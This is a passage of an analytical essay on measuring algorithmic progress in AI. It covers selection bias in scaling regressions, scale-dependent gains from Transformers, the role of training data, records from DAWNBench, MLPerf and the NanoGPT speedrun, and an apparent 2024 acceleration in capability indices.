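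The bias could run in either direction. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. The analyst then credits scale with some of the benefit of their methods and underestimates algorithmic progress. Or a company with much better methods may lead the market with a modest training run, while its rivals need huge ones. Scale then looks less useful than it is, and the analyst overestimates algorithmic progress.

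Whitfill works out the bias for a model limited only by its training data. His result can be rearranged, and the same algebra applies to compute:

estimated rate = (a + g)/(1 + λ) − g

Here a is the true rate of algorithmic progress and g is the growth rate of compute, both in doublings a year. The parameter λ measures the selection, and is 0.2 if models with twice the compute of others from the same year have methods that are better by 0.2 doublings on average. The analyst's β is then too large by a factor of 1 + λ, which lowers the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. A negative λ raises the estimated rate. The formula holds as long as λ is above −1.

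Whitfill tested the result by simulation. He took the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, set the true rate of progress to 45% a year, and generated hidden differences in quality 1,000 times for each level of correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 between quality and log dataset size, the estimated rate was 16.5% a year. With a correlation of −0.5, it was 93%. The formula gives these results if datasets grew about 2.6-fold a year and λ was 0.25 and −0.25, respectively. Whitfill warns against taking the size of these shifts too seriously, because it depends on how much he assumed quality varies.

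Whitfill also points to experiments that keep the training method fixed, where the exponent for the benefit of extra data is about 0.37, compared with the 2024 study's estimate of 0.04. Based on this difference, he suggests as a first pass that the study overstated progress by a factor of about nine.

That correction is probably too large. For selection to explain the whole gap, λ would have to be about −0.89. With the growth in data from his simulation, the formula would then give a negative true rate of progress. Part of the gap also has a simpler explanation. The experimental exponent applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove. The 2024 equation has no separate term for the loss that no model can remove, so the same improvement is a smaller proportion of the total.

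In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, developers whose models were ten times larger than others of the same period had an efficiency multiplier 6.6 points lower, on a scale where small developers are at 1 and the best at about 61. This is a little more evidence that λ is negative and progress therefore overstated, but the estimate isn't statistically significant. The unexplained differences between individual models can't be used to test this, because fitting a regression by least squares makes them uncorrelated with compute whether or not the true differences are.

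### How a release could create or hide a break

If selection were the same every year, it would distort the average rate of progress but would not usually produce a change in that rate at one date. A tooling release could alter the selection, though, by changing which laboratories can afford or manage large runs.

Suppose that true algorithmic progress is 1 doubling a year, compute grows by 2 doublings a year, and λ is zero before the release. The analyst fits separate equations to the models from before and after the release. The estimate from the earlier models is correct.

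| What happens at the release | True rate afterwards | λ afterwards | Estimated rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Large runs spread to laboratories with weaker methods | 1 | −0.25 | 2 |
| Large runs become concentrated in the best laboratories | 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Progress doubles, and large runs become concentrated in the best laboratories | 2 | 0.33 | 1 |

In the second row, the analyst finds a doubled rate of progress that never happened. In the last row, a real doubling disappears.

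Free software for distributed training, such as DeepSpeed, could lower λ by letting less expert groups train large models. The Hugging Face library could also lower it by making the best published designs available to groups with little compute. An expensive new chip could raise λ if the laboratories that bought it first also had the best methods. Nobody appears to have measured λ before and after any of these releases, so the size and even the direction of their effects are unknown.

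The cut-off test on language models uses the same scaling coefficients on both sides of each cut-off, so a change in λ affects both estimated rates alike and doesn't produce a break. But a change in compute growth can still produce one. If the average λ is −0.25, every extra doubling of compute per year adds a third of a doubling to the estimated rate of algorithmic progress.

Errors in the compute figures act like a negative λ, because random errors make compute look less useful than it is. Suppose the compute of models from the same year typically differs from the average by a factor of 10, and the analyst's figures are typically wrong by a factor of 3.8. β then comes out 25% too low, enough to make a true rate of 1 doubling a year look like 2. This matters for recent years because compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*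 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). If developers become more secretive, measured progress can therefore speed up even though nothing else has changed.

### Gains that grow with scale

Some algorithms help more at larger scale, so the effects of compute and algorithms would be hard to separate even with perfect compute figures and no selection effects. Gundlach and colleagues looked for this scale dependence in two sets of experiments.

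The first set was ablations, in which researchers replace one component of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. The test model was a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range. The AdamW optimiser gave a 1.67-fold gain over the older SGD, and a newer way of encoding word positions gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changing how the learning rate declines during training made less than a 5% difference.

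These gains do not multiply. Replacing four newer components together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, although the separate results implied 3.55. A modern Transformer's gain over an LSTM at this scale is 7.9-fold, well below the 21.7-fold implied by the separate results. The total remained below 100-fold even after including published estimates for better datasets, better tokenisation and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, whereas the 2024 study implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

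In the second set, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a power law to each family:

L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

L is the loss, 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove, and α describes how quickly the remaining, reducible loss falls as compute grows. α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so doubling the compute removes 4.5% of the reducible loss in an LSTM and 6.2% in a Transformer. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. A Transformer without its post-2017 components had an α of 0.089, which suggests those later changes help about equally at every scale.

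Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second change is the move from the Kaplan scaling rules of 2020 to the Chinchilla rules of 2022, which put more of the compute into training data. Its benefit also grows with scale at high compute. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total on a log scale. The 3.7-fold figure assumes that developers followed each set of rules, which is unclear for many models.

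The curve is extrapolated to about 130,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM run, which used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual approximation. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million, and the fits begin at 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the true gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, with the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Better-tuned LSTMs could also narrow the gap.

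The claim that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is therefore better supported than the figure of 3,360. The two families already diverge within the tested range, and the two scale-dependent changes remain the largest source of gains throughout the sensitivity tests. The estimated share of gains from other changes may be too low, though. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later estimates of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰. In both underlying studies, the gain grows with compute.

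### Faster compute growth can look like better algorithms

When an algorithm's gain depends on scale, new hardware can directly produce an apparent break in algorithmic progress. Suppose everyone has already switched to the Transformer, and its gain over the LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.3. The fits by Gundlach and colleagues imply a power of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, depending on whether the LSTM's or the Transformer's compute is used. If compute grows by g doublings a year, the measured gain grows by 0.3 × g doublings a year, even with no new algorithm.

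| Growth in compute | Measured growth in algorithmic efficiency | If other methods also add 0.45 doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 0.3 doublings a year | 0.75 doublings a year |
| 4× a year | 0.6 doublings a year | 1.05 doublings a year |

If a new chip raises compute growth from 2× to 4× a year, the measured rate of algorithmic progress doubles. If there is also a steady flow of other improvements, the rate rises by 40%. On a log plot, this looks like a trend break rather than a level shift, and the faster measured progress lasts as long as compute keeps growing at 4× a year. The same applies to software that makes larger runs possible.

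A statistical model can produce a break in estimated algorithmic progress even if compute growth stays the same. The main equation of Ho and colleagues uses the same scaling coefficients for LSTMs and Transformers. If the true exponent rose from 0.067 to 0.093 with the switch to Transformers, an equation that uses the average of 0.08 overestimates the benefit of compute before the switch and underestimates it afterward. With compute growing by 2 doublings a year, this error raises the estimated rate of algorithmic progress by about 0.65 doublings a year after the switch. Ho and colleagues also tried equations with varying exponents, including some that changed over time. These fitted almost as well as the main one, so their data can't clearly distinguish faster algorithmic progress from a change in the benefit of compute.

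The choice of baseline can determine whether a series of models shows any algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with 4.1 times more compute each year. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. But under the paper's assumptions they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

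An analyst who finds a break after a hardware release should therefore repeat the calculation with a newer reference model. If the break disappears, the likely cause is compute growth acting on an old innovation. Another check is to keep the compute or the performance target fixed. Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet series always uses AlexNet's accuracy as its target, so larger training runs elsewhere can't steepen it. But such a series misses gains that appear only in large models.

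The average rate depends heavily on the choice of scale. Using totals from an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 if compute follows its historical growth, but about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same research as showing progress of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× a year at the frontier.

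### Better data

The residual also contains improvements in training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that these account for much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He notes that the language model Qwen3 has nearly the same design as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, and he attributes almost all of the difference to larger datasets that better match the tested skills. Millidge relies mainly on his own experience, and he proposes testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

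Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven model recipes with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data raised efficiency 12-fold and newer model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Changing both together raised it 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is a third of the 44-fold gain obtained by multiplying the two separate results.

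The experiment is good evidence that data can matter more than model design, at least for small models and this kind of test. The balance may be different for frontier models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful data selection because they have limited capacity, and Forethought cites research in which filtering the data becomes harmful once there is enough compute. The result also depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection, did worse than those trained on the 2019 data, probably because the Pile's computer code, patents and scientific papers were of little help with the test questions.

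Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their reconstruction can't measure the contribution of better data. Most observational estimates include that contribution. A break after a framework release could therefore have come from a better dataset that appeared at about the same time. Adjusting for the number of training tokens would not reveal this, because the adjustment treats all text as equally useful.

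Compute can also go uncounted when it is used to produce training data. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so the 33-fold efficiency gain it implies is overstated. If more developers start training small models on the output of large ones, measured progress will accelerate partly because analysts are leaving out more of the compute.

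### Holding the recipe or the compute fixed

In his 2026 essay, Anson Ho accepted much of this criticism and called Whitfill's argument potentially devastating for the 2024 study. But he thought it was a big leap to extrapolate from small experiments across five orders of magnitude. He also noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence. He was not sure that either explanation fits the numbers.

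One remedy is to estimate the benefit of compute from models that share a training recipe. The researchers behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this with three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models of different sizes. Within a generation, the algorithms and data are the same, so differences in capability should come from compute. The equation is

capability = k·ln(compute) + b

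One estimate uses k from the LLaMA models to calculate b, the quality of the recipe, for leading models from all developers. With the average k of 0.168, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

| Generation used for k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
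| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

The method avoids most of the selection problem when estimating k, because better laboratories can't distort a comparison between models built with the same recipe, but the estimate depends heavily on which model generation the analyst uses. A lower k means that algorithms account for more of the improvement and that each unit of that improvement is equivalent to more compute. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

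The method also assumes that k is the same for every developer and at every scale. If the chosen k is 25% too low, each extra doubling of compute per year still adds a third of a doubling to the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. A jump in compute growth after a hardware release could then produce a false break in this estimate too.

An analyst can judge whether newer methods are better without knowing k by comparing models with equal compute, but still needs a scaling curve to express the gain as a saving in compute. Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that used about the same training compute but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. He estimates that the difference corresponds to progress of 2× to 5× a year. A single pair of models gives only an average rate, and part of the gain comes from better data.

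Whitfill recommends experiments that vary compute or algorithms independently. For a tooling release, researchers could train models from before and after the release date on the same data at several compute budgets, then check whether year-to-year gains become larger after the release at every budget. A break that appeared only at the largest budgets would suggest that the gains depend on scale.

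Where experiments are too expensive, Whitfill suggests finding an outside event that changes how much compute laboratories use but doesn't affect the quality of their algorithms. A chip release can't serve as this event because new chips also make experiments cheaper, which may help researchers find better algorithms. That is the effect a study of tooling releases is meant to measure.

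## Training records measured in time and money

Faster kernels and compilers should show up most directly in how long training takes and what it costs. Time-to-accuracy is the time a system needs to train a model to a fixed level of performance, and cost-to-accuracy is the price of renting the hardware for that run. Rearranging the hardware-based estimate of compute gives

training time = FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

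Suppose a run needs 240 units of arithmetic and uses eight chips, each with a peak speed of 10 units an hour. At 30% utilisation, it takes 10 hours. A library that doubles utilisation to 60% cuts this to 5 hours without changing the FLOP count.

Multiplying the time by the number of chips and the hourly price of each gives the cost:

cost = FLOP × price per chip-hour / (peak speed × utilisation)

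At $2 per chip-hour, the library cuts the bill from $160 to $80. Renting more chips shortens training but doesn't change the bill, because the total chip-hours stay the same.

### DAWNBench and the 184-fold fall in cost

DAWNBench was a Stanford contest to train models quickly or cheaply. Its main task was to reach 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, by September 2017.

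That date is a year too early. In the final tables of Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, the $12.60 entry is from September 2018, and the oldest entries are from October 2017. In April 2018, the cheapest entry still cost $49.30. The starting cost is also uncertain, because Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* puts the cost of the original entries at $1,112.64, which would make the fall 88-fold. The record had dropped to $7.43 when the contest closed in March 2020.

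Hernandez and Brown note that the dollar figure reflects better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud rental and higher utilisation. Some entries list the same hardware, so comparing them partly separates these effects. All the entries below trained a ResNet-50, so none of the improvement came from switching to a more efficient network such as EfficientNet.

| Hardware | Earlier entry | Later entry | Improvement |
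|---|---|---|---|
| One Amazon machine with 8 V100 GPUs | $358.22 (January 2018, TensorFlow) | $72.40 (April 2018, PyTorch) | 4.9-fold |
| Google Cloud TPU | $82.07 (March 2018, TensorFlow 1.7) | $58.53 (April 2018, TensorFlow 1.8) | 1.4-fold |
| Google Cloud TPU | $58.53 (April 2018, TensorFlow 1.8) | $12.60 (September 2018, TensorFlow 1.11) | 4.6-fold |
| 128 V100 GPUs | 18 min 6 s (September 2018, PyTorch) | 2 min 43 s (May 2019, TensorFlow) | 6.7-fold |

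The last row is the most informative because the type and number of chips stayed the same. The ratio of FLOP to achieved utilisation must therefore have fallen by a factor of about 6.7 in eight months, unless the entrants used different number formats. The machines may have had different networking, though. The third row is weaker evidence because the table doesn't give the TPU's generation or rental price.

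The 4.9-fold saving in the first row should not be credited to PyTorch, because PyTorch had little speed advantage of its own and the entry also used fastai, a library with its own training methods. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1* (2018) found that the speed of the fastest CIFAR-10 entry, which also used fastai, depended on low-precision arithmetic, chips that supported it, a learning rate that rises and falls in cycles, and large batches. Low precision makes the hardware faster, while the learning rate is part of the algorithm, so even a contest on fixed hardware doesn't separate hardware gains from algorithmic ones.

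Records for time alone are harder to interpret because entrants can train faster by using more chips. In the April 2018 tables from Stanford DAWN, a network called AmoebaNet trained in 1 hour 58 minutes on a sixteenth of a TPU pod (a large cluster of Google's chips) and in 1 hour 7 minutes on a quarter of one. Four times the hardware made training only 1.8 times as fast, so at a constant price per chip the faster run would have cost 2.25 times as much.

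### MLPerf and new software on old chips

The DAWNBench team helped create MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark with regular rounds. Companies often enter the same chip in more than one round, so an analyst can look for software gains on unchanged hardware.

In the June 2024 round, NVIDIA claimed records on five of nine tasks, mostly with the hardware it had used a year earlier, according to VentureBeat's *MLPerf 4.0 training results show up to 80% in AI performance gains*. David Salvator, a director at the company, said that software typically multiplies a chip design's performance by 2 to 2.5 over the design's life. If that life is three years, software adds 1 to 1.3 doublings in total, or 0.33 to 0.44 a year, about half the pace of FLOP efficiency in the AlexNet-level series.

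In the November 2025 round, NVIDIA trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to the benchmark's target in 10 minutes, 2.7 times as fast as the best run on its Blackwell chips in the previous round. Performance per chip rose by 42%, and the larger number of chips accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9. This is consistent with NVIDIA's other result, in which half as many chips took 18.79 minutes. Not all of the 42% came from better software, because NVIDIA also switched to a 4-bit number format that raises the chip's peak speed.

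The 2026 figures also don't separate the effect of software from that of other changes. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), the chipmaker AMD reports a double-digit percentage improvement in seven months on two Llama tasks, but attributes it to a combination of hardware changes, better software and a 4-bit format. The software changes that NVIDIA describes for the same round include a way to record a whole training step and replay it on the GPU.

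Software gains on any one chip must eventually level off, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. The process starts again with each new chip. A series built from such gains would therefore show repeated level shifts, and its average slope would rise only if the shifts became larger or more frequent.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun fixes more of the conditions than DAWNBench or MLPerf. Contributors use eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024), they can change the model and the training code but not the stream of training text. The starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes.

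The table shows some of the main improvements. Several records combine changes, so the labels describe the largest or clearest one.

| Type of change | Record | Training time | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch 2.5.0 (October 2024) | 13.1 to 12.0 min | 8% |
| Framework | FlexAttention, with longer passages (November 2024) | 7.2 to 5.03 min | 30% |
| Framework | Development version of PyTorch 2.9 (July 2025) | 178.0 to 173.8 s | 2.4% |
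| Framework | PyTorch 2.10 (early 2026) | 96.8 to 95.7 s | 1.1% |
| Kernel | FlashAttention 3 (September 2025) | 168.7 to 163.9 s | 2.9% |
| Precision | 16-bit activations (November 2024) | 8.2 to 7.8 min | 5% |
| Precision | 8-bit output layer and other changes (January 2025) | 204 to 188.5 s | 7.6% |
| Algorithm | Muon optimiser (October 2024) | 31.4 to 24.9 min | 21% |
| Algorithm | New activation function and other design changes (October 2024) | 22.3 to 15.2 min | 32% |
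| Algorithm | Extra connections between layers (November 2024) | 10.8 to 8.2 min | 24% |
| Algorithm | N-gram hints (October 2026) | 39.9 to 6.7 s | 83% |

The three PyTorch upgrades together reduced training time by about 12%, or 0.18 of a doubling in speed. By March 2026, contributors had made training 31 times as fast, which is almost five doublings, so the upgrades account for less than 4% of the progress on a log scale. FlexAttention, a PyTorch component for controlling which parts of a text a model compares, accounts for about another 10% of that progress.

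Not every upgrade made training faster. When the organisers reran an existing record with a newer PyTorch in May 2025, it took 180.8 seconds instead of 179.8. They had also changed some constants for the 8-bit arithmetic. That change probably explains why the next few records, including the July 2025 upgrade, seem to have narrowly missed the target with a loss of 3.281. The organisers let those records stand.

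METR classified the first 77 records by the origin of the idea. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest contributed a factor of 1.6. Much of the early progress therefore came from catching up with published research. The contest measures how quickly people applied those ideas to one small model, and people can apply ideas much faster than the field discovers them.

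Engineering played a larger part in some periods. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* roughly estimates the time saved by individual changes made between July and October 2025. The estimates add up to 19 seconds for machine learning changes and 9 seconds for engineering changes, 3 of them from FlashAttention 3.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes only a 1.1-fold gain from 2024 to 2026 to factors other than a lower FLOP count. The FLOP figures are estimates made with AI coding assistants, but token counts also suggest that most of the gain came from less computation. By February 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, contributors had made training 15 times as fast while cutting the number of tokens used by a factor of 13.7.

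The two results are compatible if the engineering work mostly kept utilisation from falling. Many records used smaller batches or fewer layers, which can leave a GPU with too little work. FlexAttention fits both categories because it lets a model skip some comparisons, which can reduce FLOP as well as time.

The 2024 baseline already included FlashAttention and torch.compile, so the contest provides little evidence of their original effect. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates this from the cost of training GPT-2 XL, a larger model, which fell from about $50,000 in 2019 to $672 in 2024. Cheaper hardware explains roughly a factor of 10 and lower FLOP a factor of 3, leaving a factor of about 2.25 for utilisation and other software gains, or just over one doubling in five years. But the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the software share might be negligible or much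 larger.

The cost has continued to fall. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who reached GPT-2's level for about $73 in January 2026, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Karpathy calculates that the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, but part of that fall came from cheaper hardware.

### Whether records came faster after an upgrade

The table uses the dates in *Modded-NanoGPT* for a simple comparison of progress in the 30 days before and after four of the tool changes. Progress is measured in doublings of training speed, excluding the change itself.

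| Tool | Adopted | Immediate gain | 30 days before | 30 days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 2.5.0 | 18 October 2024 | 0.13 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| FlexAttention | 19 November 2024 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| PyTorch 2.9 (development version) | 13 July 2025 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.04 |
| FlashAttention 3 | 3 September 2025 | 0.04 | Under 0.01 | 0.16 |

Progress slowed after the first two changes and sped up after the last two. The PyTorch 2.5.0 result reverses with 60-day windows, which show 1.26 doublings before the change and 1.75 after. Progress therefore did not consistently accelerate after the changes, although each tool's immediate effect is easy to see.

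The timing of the records depends heavily on who is taking part. Nobody set a record between 6 June and 4 October 2024. Contributors then set 15 in eleven weeks, beginning with the Muon optimiser, an algorithm rather than a tool release. The faster progress after July 2025 also coincides with the arrival of one contributor, who set 9 of the next 16 records. The PyTorch upgrade came on the day of that person's first record, so anyone testing for a trend break could easily attribute it to the wrong cause.

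FlexAttention offers some evidence that a tool can lead to new ideas. Five days after its adoption, another contributor cut training time by a further 7% by gradually widening the span of text that the model compares over the course of training. Later records used other attention patterns. Even with these gains, progress was slower than before.

AI agents are a newer research tool. METR counts four records up to March 2026 that credit an agent alongside a person, and each cut the training time by only 0.5% to 1.3%. One agent found that a setting had not been taking effect in compiled code for months, which the human contributors had missed.

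### The current record and what it rewards

Progress became much faster after March 2026. The record fell from 204 seconds in January 2025 to 86 in March 2026, or 1.25 doublings in 14 months. It then fell to 6.7 seconds by 28 October, another 3.7 doublings in about seven months. Two records account for 90% of that later gain, and no framework upgrade explains them. The earlier one, from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds, combined changes to the model, optimiser, number format and GPU code. With so few large jumps at the end of the series, it is too early to tell whether the underlying pace has changed.

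*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the latest record. CPUs that had been mostly idle build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in a 37-billion-token dataset. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. A count of the GPU's operations would leave out the work done by the CPUs.

The method's gain also depends on the test text. Some test passages, including parts of *Moby-Dick*, appear a few times in the hint collection, and the loss on several of them falls from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2. Brunborg says most of the gain comes from more ordinary phrases and text, but better prediction of repeated web text may not help as much with other tasks.

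Other ideas from the contest have proved useful elsewhere. Developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, and an October 2024 version of the speedrun code cut the cost of training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-2's level from $576 to $233. But Jordan and colleagues expect that some of the other methods won't work at larger scales, so the contest's rate of progress can't simply be applied to frontier models.

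## The 2024 acceleration in general capability measures

The efficiency series and training records show no clear break at a tooling release. But several analysts have found that progress on broader measures of what the best AI models can do sped up sharply in 2024. These measures track capability rather than efficiency, so they also rise when developers use more compute.

### One scale for many benchmarks

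A single benchmark rarely covers a long period, because early models score close to zero on hard tests and later ones score close to 100% on easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and the predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the same function as in the ImageNet equation, and α describes how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. For WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, the researchers set the difficulty to 0 and α to 1. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 then implies a WinoGrande score of 83%, and GPT-5's 2.65 implies 93%.

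The method can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They didn't include dates or compute, so the method doesn't assume any particular trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with newer data and a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

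Frontier capability rose by an average of 0.55 units a year. The researchers estimate that better algorithms contributed about 0.3 of those units and growth in compute contributed the rest. A change in this rate could therefore come from either source.

### The break in April 2024

When the researchers fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, the best-fitting date for the bend was April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Epoch AI separately analyzed the index using 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025 and found almost the same date.

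| Series | Estimated break | Slope before | Slope after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | April 2024 | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95× |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85× |

The two results rest on largely the same models and test scores, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

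The 17 models here are fewer than the 24 in the earlier example, where even a doubled rate was hard to detect, but they lie much closer to the trend. Epoch AI's fit statistics imply that they are typically about 3 points from it, or four months of progress at the old pace, compared with 16 months in the example. The statistics also imply that adding the bend removes about 42% of the squared error around a single straight line, which corresponds to a test statistic of about 10. Doornik's threshold for a series of 100 observations is 6.7, although a series of 17 needs a higher one.

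Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on 2,000 resampled versions of the data. The bent line did better about 80% or 90% of the time, depending on how heavily the criterion penalised its extra parameters. The 90% interval for the acceleration runs from 1.3× to 3.1×, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. These figures may still understate the uncertainty, because a series of records can't fall, and one exceptional model can keep it above the trend for months.

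Growth in training compute is unlikely to explain the whole change. At the average benefit of compute in the LLaMA models (k = 0.168), adding 0.337 units a year would require the yearly growth factor of compute to become 7.4 times as large, for example by rising from 4× to about 30×. The factor would have to rise 17-fold under the paper's lowest estimate of the effect of compute and 5-fold under its highest.

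### Fast detection and false alarms

The Rosetta Stone paper also tested how quickly its method would detect an acceleration. It simulated models and benchmarks, fitted a line with one bend at the best-fitting date, and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio. With moderate noise and all models accelerating, the method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months.

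Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up.

This speed comes with a high rate of false alarms. In simulated series with no acceleration, the method found one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. A conventional test aims for 5%. If one series in five contained an acceleration and the method caught all of them, it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones per 100 series.

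The researchers recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. The historical data did not trigger an alarm, because the measured acceleration of 1.95× fell just short of the 2× threshold. The case for a real change in 2024 therefore depends more on the later comparisons than on this detector.

### Comparing eight possible curves

A line with one bend can fit the data better than a straight line even when the true trend is a smooth curve. In its April 2026 follow-up, Epoch AI compared eight possible trends. Three were a single straight line, a line that could bend once, and two unconnected lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five were curves that steepen gradually, ranging from a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

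Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training process rewards the successful ones.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more observation and repeated. The main criterion was the average error over the following six months. This guards against a common weakness of flexible curves, which can match past data closely and still forecast badly.

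| Measure | Evidence of acceleration? |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes |
| METR's time horizon, on a log scale | Yes |
| Combined index of mathematics tests | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | No |

Across the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models, which is a level shift combined with a trend break. But several of the smooth curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the data don't establish that the change was sudden. A smooth acceleration would have no break date to match to a release.

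A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML V2. Models in this test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers haven't emphasised in recent reinforcement learning. That could explain the lack of acceleration, but there is also so little data from before reasoning models that a real break could have gone undetected.

### Time horizons

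METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long they take a human expert. METR saw a possible change in 2024, when its doubling time fell from seven months to four. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40% in the same kind of data and dated it to October 2024.

The time horizon and the capability scale agree fairly well. In the Rosetta Stone paper, capability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. At that rate, the April 2024 break would shorten the horizon's doubling time from 6.4 months to 3.3 months, close to the change METR observed.

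Newer horizon figures are much less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months later. These estimates imply 1.3 doublings in that time, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could be anything from almost nothing to nearly four doublings.

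The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR can't tell how far a model's ability extends without enough tasks that the model fails. Understanding AI therefore warned that the acceleration in the most recent months might be a statistical artefact. This doesn't undermine the evidence for the 2024 change, which occurred when most of the tasks were still too hard for the best models.

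### Why reasoning models are the likeliest cause

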